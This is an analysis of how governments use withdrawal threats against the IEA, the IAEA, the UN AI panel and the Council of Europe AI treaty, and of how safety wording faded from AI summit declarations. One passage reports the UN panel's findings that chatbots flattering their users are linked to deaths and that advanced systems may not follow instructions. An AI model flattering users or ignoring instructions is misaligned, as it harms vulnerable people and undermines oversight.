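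Birol gave a better reason at the launch in November 2025. According to New Energy World, he said governments' policies now diverged so much that policymakers needed new scenarios. If governments are abandoning their plans, a scenario that ignores plans becomes more informative. But the same American election produced both the pressure and the better argument, so their effects are hard to separate. The agency did not respond when Inside Climate News asked, for *International Energy Report Projects a Slower Transition to Renewables*, whether pressure had played a part. Fear of losing the United States probably contributed, but the explicit threat did not bring the scenario back. At most, the threat affected how prominently the agency presented the current policies scenario, which the 2025 outlook discusses before the stated policies scenario.

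In February 2026 Wright went further, giving the agency a year to drop its support for net zero or risk losing the United States, according to IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026). Deleting the net-zero scenario would take away something European governments used, whereas the earlier change had only added a scenario. European governments played down the threat, and EU leaders called the agency a "trusted pillar" of the energy community, Euronews (2026) reported. Birol said the agency had not decided whether to keep the scenario, according to Industrial Info Resources.

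Wright repeated the threat in September, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). The agency's next outlook, published on 19 November 2026, nevertheless has both a net-zero and a current-policies scenario, according to Down To Earth's *COP31*. Blackmon, in *The Real News In IEA’s 2026 Global Outlook*, a commentary hostile to climate policy, points out that the press release never mentions net zero. The omission could be a concession in emphasis, but war in Iran also cut off the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which gave an agency founded to deal with oil shocks a strong reason to lead with energy security. The IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026), a chapter page for that outlook, still listed the United States as a member.

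The United States could manage without the International Energy Agency's forecasts because it has its own Energy Information Administration and plenty of private forecasters. If it left, it would lose its say over the agency's work and its place in decisions about emergency stocks, such as the release of 400 million barrels of crude oil that the agency coordinated in March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war energy shock to permanently reshape global energy sector, says IEA*. The agency would lose money and the participation of a very large oil producer. Dabbs and Schonhardt, Evans and Nam, and Industrial Info Resources put the American share of its budget at about 14 percent, while Offshore Engineer, carrying a Reuters report, says the United States provides about a quarter of its funding.

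Wright's threat is more believable than it would have been a few years ago, because the administration has announced that it is leaving many bodies, including the UN's climate science panel, though not the energy agency.

### North Korea and the special inspection

Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel to safety inspections of AI. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. A state may leave the treaty if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

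North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and it submitted its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May, according to the IAEA. Inspectors took samples, and the results did not match the declaration, which suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it had stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused and called the sites military installations.

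In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection in North Korea, the first time the agency had used this power under a safeguards agreement, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). The agency's Board of Governors backed Blix on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea became the first state to give notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later argued, in a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated, that demanding access to its military sites was "tantamount to demanding" that it disarm itself.

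The IAEA did not back down, and on 1 April its Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, according to the United Nations. The United States opened talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" the withdrawal. In a joint statement, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force and agreed to keep talking.

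North Korea gained more by suspending its notice of withdrawal from the treaty than it would have by revoking it. In a statement published by the United Nations (1994), it claimed that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993 and that it was allowing limited inspections out of goodwill. So it stayed in the treaty, kept inspectors away from the disputed sites and could still threaten to leave.

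The crisis worsened in 1994, when North Korea removed the spent fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors make the measurements they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In June North Korea resigned from the IAEA, which is a separate step from leaving the treaty, and the American government considered air strikes. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations.

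The resulting deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, required North Korea to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plant for separating plutonium, and to let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States undertook to arrange the supply of two new reactors, of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. According to the American nuclear security organisation NTI, routine inspections of North Korea's other facilities would resume once the parties had signed a contract to supply the reactors. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium until a significant part of the project had been built, so the inspection that Blix had demanded in 1993 was now years away.

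The United States and its allies made a large concession. They paid to keep North Korea in the treaty and agreed to postpone what the IAEA's inspectors wanted. The IAEA never withdrew its finding, and the inspectors held to their demand. The bargaining model has only two parties, so it leaves out the role a powerful third party played here.

The withdrawal notice got North Korea direct talks with the United States in 1993, but it was not North Korea's only source of leverage. By the summer of 1994 the Americans were worried mainly about the plutonium, and they would have had reason to bargain over it even if North Korea had never threatened to leave.

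North Korea's alternative to staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was to build a nuclear weapon, and it had little foreign trade or investment to lose by leaving. The treaty's other members would lose their inspectors' access, and they feared that a first withdrawal would encourage others just before a 1995 conference on whether to extend the treaty indefinitely.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and, with its partners, halted the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other governments disputed this reasoning, and the treaty's members have never settled North Korea's legal status. North Korea tested a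 nuclear weapon in 2006.

North Korea's departure ended the IAEA's access, but the agency continued to scrutinise the country and was still briefing its Board on it in June 2025, more than 22 years later.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran belongs to the same treaty and has the same right to leave on three months' notice. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Iran announced it would open another enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities.

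Members of Iran's parliament called for withdrawal in 2025, but Iran did not give notice. Instead, a law that took effect on 2 July suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency pulled its remaining inspectors out of the country. Although Iran had not withdrawn, inspectors could no longer verify the location or condition of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

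In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The procedures gave Iran more say over access to the bombed sites, which was the closest the agency came to a concession. Iran warned that it would abandon them if UN sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany had already started the process of restoring the sanctions and went ahead with it, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. After the Board passed another resolution in November demanding information and access, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

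Iran carried out the smaller threat, to stop cooperating, and got no sanctions relief in return. The larger threat, to withdraw, was harder to use. Membership supports Iran's claim to a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Other governments would read a withdrawal as a decision to build a bomb, and two of them had just shown they were willing to attack. Iran's outside option was therefore worse than North Korea's had been, even though Iran's nuclear programme was more advanced.

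The effect of the Board's finding is hard to isolate because the first bombs fell a day later, and Iran cited both the finding and the attacks when it cut off cooperation. The war of 2026 makes it even harder to treat Iran's position on inspections as a response to the agency alone.

### Notice periods as bargaining time

The UPU reached its settlement 22 days before the American withdrawal would have taken effect, and North Korea suspended its notice one day before its own withdrawal would have. Late deals are to be expected, because until the deadline is close both sides can wait to see whether the other gives way, and a government that settles early may wonder whether it could have got more.

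The length of the notice period affects who can take part. A year gave the UPU time to prepare proposals, hold a postal ballot and assemble delegates from most of the world. Members still had to hurry, because their next regular congress, in August 2020, was due ten months after the United States would have left. Three months was enough for the Security Council to pass a resolution and for two governments to talk, but hardly enough to redesign a safeguards system with every member of the treaty.

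A threat made without written notice has no such effect. IEA members can leave on twelve months' written notice, but Wright has only set a political deadline of February 2027, and nothing happens automatically on that date. If the United States gives notice then, it will remain a member until early 2028, and the other governments will have another year to bargain. They have less reason to give up the net-zero scenario before it gives notice.

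### Where the comparison with AI fails

All three organisations in these disputes are based on treaties that states can leave, so a government can give notice and set a date for its departure. The AI summits and the scientific assessments of AI have no member states, so a government cannot set the same kind of deadline there. A company can keep a new model out of the European market without a notice period, so the Commission may learn of the decision too late to negotiate.

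The damage caused by leaving also differs. An American exit would have disrupted mail in countries that had no part in the dispute, which gave nearly every member of the UPU a reason to settle. A government that boycotts a scientific report on AI does far less damage, since the report still comes out. The IEA's work is more like that of the UN's AI panel, but the IEA depends on its members' dues, and the panel collects none.

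The nuclear comparison is least exact for inspection, although that is where it is most tempting. The IAEA had a legal right to ask North Korea for access, and it had physical samples that contradicted the country's declaration. When North Korea refused, the IAEA's Board could find it in breach of an agreement it had signed. No international body has a comparable right to send inspectors into AI laboratories around the world, and the European Commission's powers cover only developers that do business in the EU. A government that declines to join a voluntary test of AI models breaks no safeguards agreement and can usually carry on as before.

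## The United States and the two international scientific assessments of AI

In February 2026, the United States declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report* and, within ten days, voted against the appointment of the UN's AI panel. These are the only ways a government can oppose such assessments, because it cannot stop scientists from reading published research on AI. North Korea and Iran, by contrast, could keep inspectors out of their nuclear sites.

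### The second safety report

The United States had supported the first edition. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali counts 100 contributing experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, and the US Department of Commerce is named in the report. The edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump returned to office, so the support mostly reflected the Biden administration's choices.

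The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, backed by about 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the United States was not among them. American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a reporter asked about the decision.

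One possible explanation is that the administration disliked the findings. The report concluded that the evidence for several risks had "grown substantially" and that methods for managing those risks were still insufficient. The other possible explanation is that the United States was refusing almost everything of this kind, regardless of content. It had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, and in the weeks before the report appeared it had announced its withdrawal from dozens of international bodies.

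The second explanation seems more likely, because signing a report without policy recommendations would have committed the United States to very little. But if officials had ruled out signing from the start, they would have had little reason to comment on drafts, so the report's content may have mattered towards the end. The comments would help settle this.

Either way, the United States did not participate, and there is no sign that it made its support conditional on a change. The practical loss was small, since the leading American AI companies still reviewed the report. Bengio regretted the absence mainly because wider agreement makes such a report more useful.

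### From consensus to a recorded vote

The dispute over the UN panel developed more slowly and is better documented. The General Assembly founded the panel on 26 August 2025, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, India's delegate later recalled that the Assembly had adopted the terms by consensus. This means that no state, including the United States, asked for a vote.

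Four weeks later, on 24 September, the United States publicly rejected international governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025). He spoke the day before the Dialogue was due to launch. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the speech as opposition to every multilateral initiative on governing AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that China's vice foreign minister spoke immediately after Kratsios and backed a central role for the UN. The United States repeated its position that year in the General Assembly's disarmament committee,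 where it called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive".

In a January 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are the standard summary of climate science, and its counterpart for biodiversity. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) notes doubts about whether a president can withdraw the country from such bodies without Congress.

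Governments have a real role in the climate panel, the IPCC, which makes it a useful comparison for the AI panel. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations over AI. By leaving the IPCC, the United States gave up a chance to argue over the wording of those summaries. Governments never had that chance with the AI panel, so the appointment of its 40 members was one of the few points at which an opponent could formally object.

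On 12 February Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, requested a recorded vote on the panel's appointment. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members did not vote, which could reflect doubts about the panel or simply absence. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one panel member, Andrei Neznamov, over links to Russian state institutions, and not because of the UN's mandate.

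Lovelace called the panel an overreach and said that the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) reported that she also called the selection "non-transparent" and said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Of the complaints, only the one about selection concerned something the UN could readily fix. Guterres replied that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates, which does little to explain why these 40 people were chosen over the others. The panel has two American members, the most the rules allow, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. It also has two members from China.

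Other governments expressed more regret than anger. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter, and Mexico said much the same while praising the panel's balance. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain also supported the panel but urged its members to publish their operating procedures, according to the United Nations. This request was close to the American complaint about transparency, but Britain wanted the panel to succeed.

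No delegation in the UN's summary offered to change the panel to win American support, and the United States had not said what change would win it. On the same afternoon, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's inspection unit without a vote, so the United States was still taking part in some UN oversight while it objected to this panel.

### Opposing the process and turning up anyway

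At the New Delhi summit later in February, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI outright and explained his position more fully (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that the best rules are those that existing regulators write for particular sectors and uses.

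On 1 June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided how far to go, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

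The next day, Trump signed an order under which AI developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The administration evidently sees some use in frontier AI examinations if Americans conduct them.

When the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, more than 30 delegations spoke, but the transcript shows no American speaker. The United States did attend the first full session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, although it had called the forum an overreach five months earlier. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as working-level participation.

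Sending a junior delegation lets a government follow a process with little effort and without endorsing it. The delegation doesn't show that the policy had softened, and the speeches that autumn suggest it had not. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI, which he proposed to rename "superintelligence", and mocked warnings that it could kill everyone. He also said the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law against abuses, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

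Kratsios told the Security Council the following day that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that at the same meeting the heads of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged governments to cooperate on the risks of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, considered the administration isolated even compared with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

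The only difference from 2025 was that Kratsios said he supported international dialogue. That fits the decision to attend in Geneva, and he may simply have been describing that decision.

### The argument from sovereignty, and the reply

A better case for the American position than slogans about globalism could begin with who would pay for global rules. According to the UN panel, the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, so most governments could support limits on frontier AI at little cost to their own industries. American voters could not remove a General Assembly majority that regulated AI badly, as they can a Congress.

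The UN usually replies that the panel makes no rules. Its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in 2025 that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", NBC News reported. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because Kratsios was worried about what the process could lead to.

There is some evidence for that worry. Secretary-General Guterres told members at the panel's first meeting in March 2026 that their work was scientific and that it would help decision-makers move from shared facts to "effective guardrails" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In Geneva he called for a global system to govern AI. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. They must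 hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results go into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

A government that opposes the policies a scientific assessment could lead to has a reason to object early. Refusing to go along becomes more awkward once 40 scientists have agreed on the facts and nearly every other state has based a policy on them.

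The United States risks little more than awkwardness, though. General Assembly resolutions on AI would not bind it, and neither would a treaty it declined to ratify. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the United States has a veto there. It doesn't need to oppose the collection of evidence now to keep its right to refuse each later step.

The claim that the panel exceeds the UN's mandate is even weaker. Article 13 of the UN Charter directs the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, and a yearly review of AI research looks very much like such a study. Lovelace's own list of the UN's core missions includes peace and security, and the Security Council has discussed AI as a peace and security issue at a meeting Kratsios attended.

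Sovereignty also looks different to countries with no frontier developers. Kratsios urged other governments to legislate for their own people, but they can't do that well without knowing what AI systems can do. Uganda's delegate told the panel in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Morocco's delegate said that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies creating it. Such countries need a shared assessment before they can regulate AI nationally, as Kratsios recommends. Helberg's proposal has a similar requirement, because governments that want to coordinate on cyberattacks and deepfakes need some common account of how serious these threats are.

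The United States also fears authoritarian influence on the panel. The fear has a basis elsewhere, since the administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chinese and Russian members are a small minority of the panel and none can veto a finding, but they could still help to weaken one because the panel prefers consensus.

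The American argument is much stronger against the Dialogue, where governments negotiate, than against the panel. Yet the United States sent an official to the Dialogue and voted against the panel.

### Whether American opposition changed the science

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. Its findings were unlikely to placate Washington. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also noted that AI development is concentrated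 in two countries, one of them the United States.

Ressa did not appear to be making a concession when she told reporters, according to The National, that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

The report is nevertheless cautious, as Ressa had warned the General Assembly in June. She said states would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to settle on middle positions.

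The panel's members split into seven working groups, each covering a theme such as economics or human rights. Any member could read every group's drafts, attend its meetings, challenge the wording and add evidence. A smaller editorial group, also open to all members, handled urgent decisions between the full panel's weekly meetings. At the end, each member could approve the full text or withhold approval, and the report would record the disagreement. Nobody withheld approval. Unlike a government in the weapons talks, a dissenting scientist could not hold up the report.

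The short schedule also made the members careful. They first met in March, gathered in person once, in Madrid in April, and had to finish by the end of June. Bengio added that research on AI's effects takes months or years to appear, so some of the evidence governments want doesn't exist yet. These constraints are enough to explain the caution without any American pressure.

The Assembly also required the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive" in August 2025, before Kratsios spoke, so the lack of policy recommendations was not a retreat in response to his criticism. American diplomats may have helped to get that wording, but if so, they got it through ordinary negotiation, several months before they opposed the result.

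Bengio kept to the rule against recommending policies because he thought recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. In June, most of the open pressure was for recommendations. The developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. India wanted the panel to adhere strictly to its mandate and give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks. The co-chairs disappointed some of their strongest supporters by declining to recommend policies. The panel did not avoid recommendations entirely, since The National reported that it urged governments to cooperate more and to invest in technical expertise.

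American opposition could still affect the panel's later work by limiting its funding. At the June briefing, Bengio asked states to pay for more in-person meetings, and a hostile United States is unlikely to contribute. The panel has started to publish short briefs on particular topics and owes a full report in time for the May Dialogue, so a shortage of money would limit how much it can cover.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants saw the panel's report and the safety report converging on points including biological risks and cyberattacks. But the reports have Bengio in common, and Ressa said that the panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis, so their agreement is not an independent check.

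Outside critics also worry about the panel's independence, but mostly because of industry influence, whereas Lovelace feared authoritarian governments. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that industry pays for much of the field's research. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in a Tech Policy Press article, listed by Tanner and colleagues, that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

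Part of the difficulty goes back to the founding negotiations. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some light oversight of the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The states then settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should make its working rules. All member governments decide the climate panel's policy on conflicts of interest, whereas the AI panel's scientists have had to work out much of theirs themselves. Ressa told the Assembly that members keep their disclosures of interests up to date and strictly limit who can enter meetings or see documents. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders have to take much of their operation on trust, so Britain was right to ask for published procedures.

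Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, sees a bias in how AI is defined. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision removed the reference to humans, and the UN panel's definition also leaves out objectives, describing AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality hides the companies that make the choices. The criticism has some force, since governments often copy definitions into law. But a definition of a machine need not name its maker, and Salvaggio also quotes the panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

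## Summit declarations and the Council of Europe treaty: wording changed to win signatures

The scientists on the UN panel could finish their report without any government's approval. Diplomats drafting a treaty or summit declaration are in a weaker position because their text matters more if powerful states sign it, so a government that might refuse can influence the wording. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the best place to see this because several of its drafts are public.

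### How the treaty's rules for companies changed

Negotiations on the treaty began in 2022. The observers, including the United States, Canada and Japan, had no vote. By June 2023 the United States was leading a push to keep private companies out of the treaty. The news site Euractiv warned in an article reposted as *EU's AI ambitions at risk* that this might make the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on".

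The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was the negotiating committee chair's text of July 2023. It covered any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether a ministry or a company ran it. The article setting out this scope was an opening proposal that the committee had not yet discussed, so the later changes were not a retreat from anything governments had agreed.

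By December the committee had three competing versions, shown side by side in its second-reading draft. One kept the chair's approach. Another applied the treaty to public authorities and anyone acting for them, and required only "appropriate steps" about other private bodies. A third, a compromise, covered everyone in principle but let governments deal with private-sector risks "progressively".

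The talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The United States proposed exempting companies by default and letting each country decide whether to include them. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the European Commission opposed this proposal on human rights grounds.

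The five were threatening to stay out of the treaty rather than leave it, but they attached a demand, and the bargaining model applies with little change. Their threat was easy to believe because the treaty offered them no money or market access, so they would have lost almost nothing by refusing to sign.

The Europeans had more to lose, because the treaty would have had less power and reach without the American, Canadian and Japanese signatures, as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a wider pattern in which fewer states ratify human rights treaties that have more rigid provisions.

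The EU also had fairly little to lose from a concession, because its own AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty contained. People in countries without such a law stood to lose more.

Under the final text, each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change this choice at any time.

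The United States got much of what it wanted, but not the automatic exemption. Under its proposal, a country that took no action would have had no obligations concerning companies. The final clause gives every party some obligation and requires it to report on this to the other parties within two years of joining. But "other appropriate measures" is loose enough that a government could plausibly offer a voluntary code of conduct and say it had met the obligation.

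Before the last round of treaty talks in March 2024, Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned of a "blank check for Big Tech". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

The threat not to sign explains the final clause better than the human rights tradition does, because the chair had worked in that tradition and still proposed a single rule for public authorities and private actors. Some of the inequality between the two might still have appeared without American pressure. Human rights treaties traditionally place duties on states, and Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe affected how it deals with public authorities and private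 actors.

### National security, safety and bans

The national security exemption also grew during the negotiations. The July 2023 draft had no general exemption and allowed exceptions to its principles only where existing law permitted them. Three of the four alternatives in the December draft exempted activities that protect "essential" national security interests, if those activities comply with international law. The final text drops "essential", covers anything "related to" protecting national security, and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". A government could therefore argue that even an unlawful surveillance programme falls outside the treaty, although the programme would still break other law.

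This change is harder to attribute to the Americans, because European governments also guard their intelligence services, and the EU's AI Act has its own exemption for military, defence and national security uses. The complete exclusion of defence was hardly a concession to anyone, because the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute already puts national defence outside the Council's remit.

The drafters also weakened the passage on safety. In July 2023 the article was headed "Safety, security and robustness" and obliged governments to ensure that adequate requirements were in place. In the final treaty it is headed "Reliability", and governments are to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. Under the July draft, governments had to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI,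 while under the final text they have to "assess the need" for one. The December draft had separate articles on protecting health and protecting whistleblowers, but the final treaty has neither.

The negotiators did not weaken every provision. The final treaty still requires, where appropriate, testing AI systems before first use, and it extends this requirement to significantly modified systems. The negotiators also kept the right to complain to an authority, which in December was in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement.

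### Who signed, and who is bound

All five governments that had threatened not to sign did sign, so the concession worked if its aim was to win their signatures. The United States, Britain and Israel signed on 5 September 2024, the first day they could, and Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025.

None of the five has ratified the treaty, so none is bound by it. The only ratification came on 15 May 2026 from the EU, which had resisted the change. The five also haven't had to say how they would treat companies, because a signatory can wait until it ratifies to make that declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Norway has promised to apply the main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

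The EU's ratification does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, and no EU country has signed in its own name. So for now, those three would have to come from the 15 member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or Britain.

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the treaty's value will depend on whether countries beyond Europe ratify it. By that standard, the concession has achieved very little so far. The American administration that took office four months after the United States signed rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to seek ratification. The looser wording applies to every party, so Armenia or Georgia could use the flexibility that the Americans negotiated even if the United States never joins.

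### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

Governments at first signed summit declarations more freely, as one might expect, since the declarations are not binding. At Bletchley in 2023, governments including the United States and China agreed that "substantial risks" might arise from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from failures to control it, according to the UK government. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers signed a more specific statement, which recognised that "severe risks could be posed" by AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States and Britain signed it, but China is not listed as a signatory.

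The Paris declaration of February 2025 was already milder. It listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among its priorities, stated that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. It did not mention weapons or loss of control. Much of it covered access to AI for poorer countries, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed it, including China and India.

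The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. His speech is the closest thing to an official American explanation. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following the United States.

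Taken at face value, these objections could hardly both be met in one text. The United States complained that other governments wanted too much regulation and worried too much about safety, while Britain wanted a clearer and tougher document. Neither publicly offered to sign in return for particular changes, and France published the declaration without their signatures.

### The word "safe" disappears

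Four months later the leaders of the G7 met in Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. It promoted "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and did not contain the word "safety". In 2023, when Japan chaired the group, the G7's phrase had been "safe, secure and trustworthy". Such statements require the agreement of all G7 members, so the United States could have blocked this one.

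The next summit declaration came from New Delhi in February 2026, and this time both the United States and Britain signed. The number of endorsements depends on the date. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The list published with the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration on an Indian embassy's website has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes governments that agree on little else, among them China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

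The declaration is softer on safety than the Paris text. Its passage on the subject, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation". They say it is important to better understand "potential security aspects" but give no example. The declaration never uses the words "safety" or "risk" but uses "voluntary" ten times. It also drops the praise for Bletchley and Seoul.

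| Text | Wording on danger or safety | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "substantial risks" from misuse or loss of control | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
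| G7, June 2025 | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI | The G7's members | Agreed | Not a member |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | 87 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed |

Firmer wording doesn't always lose signatures, and whether a phrase deters a country from signing depends on who is in office. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which named loss of control as a danger. The American government of 2023 shared that concern, and the declaration required little of anyone.

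### Did the hosts simply want something else?

Each host chose its own agenda, and hosts may have given safety lower priority for their own reasons rather than because drafters diluted these texts to please Washington. France was already calling its meeting the AI Action Summit in May 2024, six months before the American election, so the change of emphasis in Paris cannot have been a response to President Trump. Shortly before the G7 summit, Canada's AI minister announced that the country would focus less on regulation and more on economic benefits.

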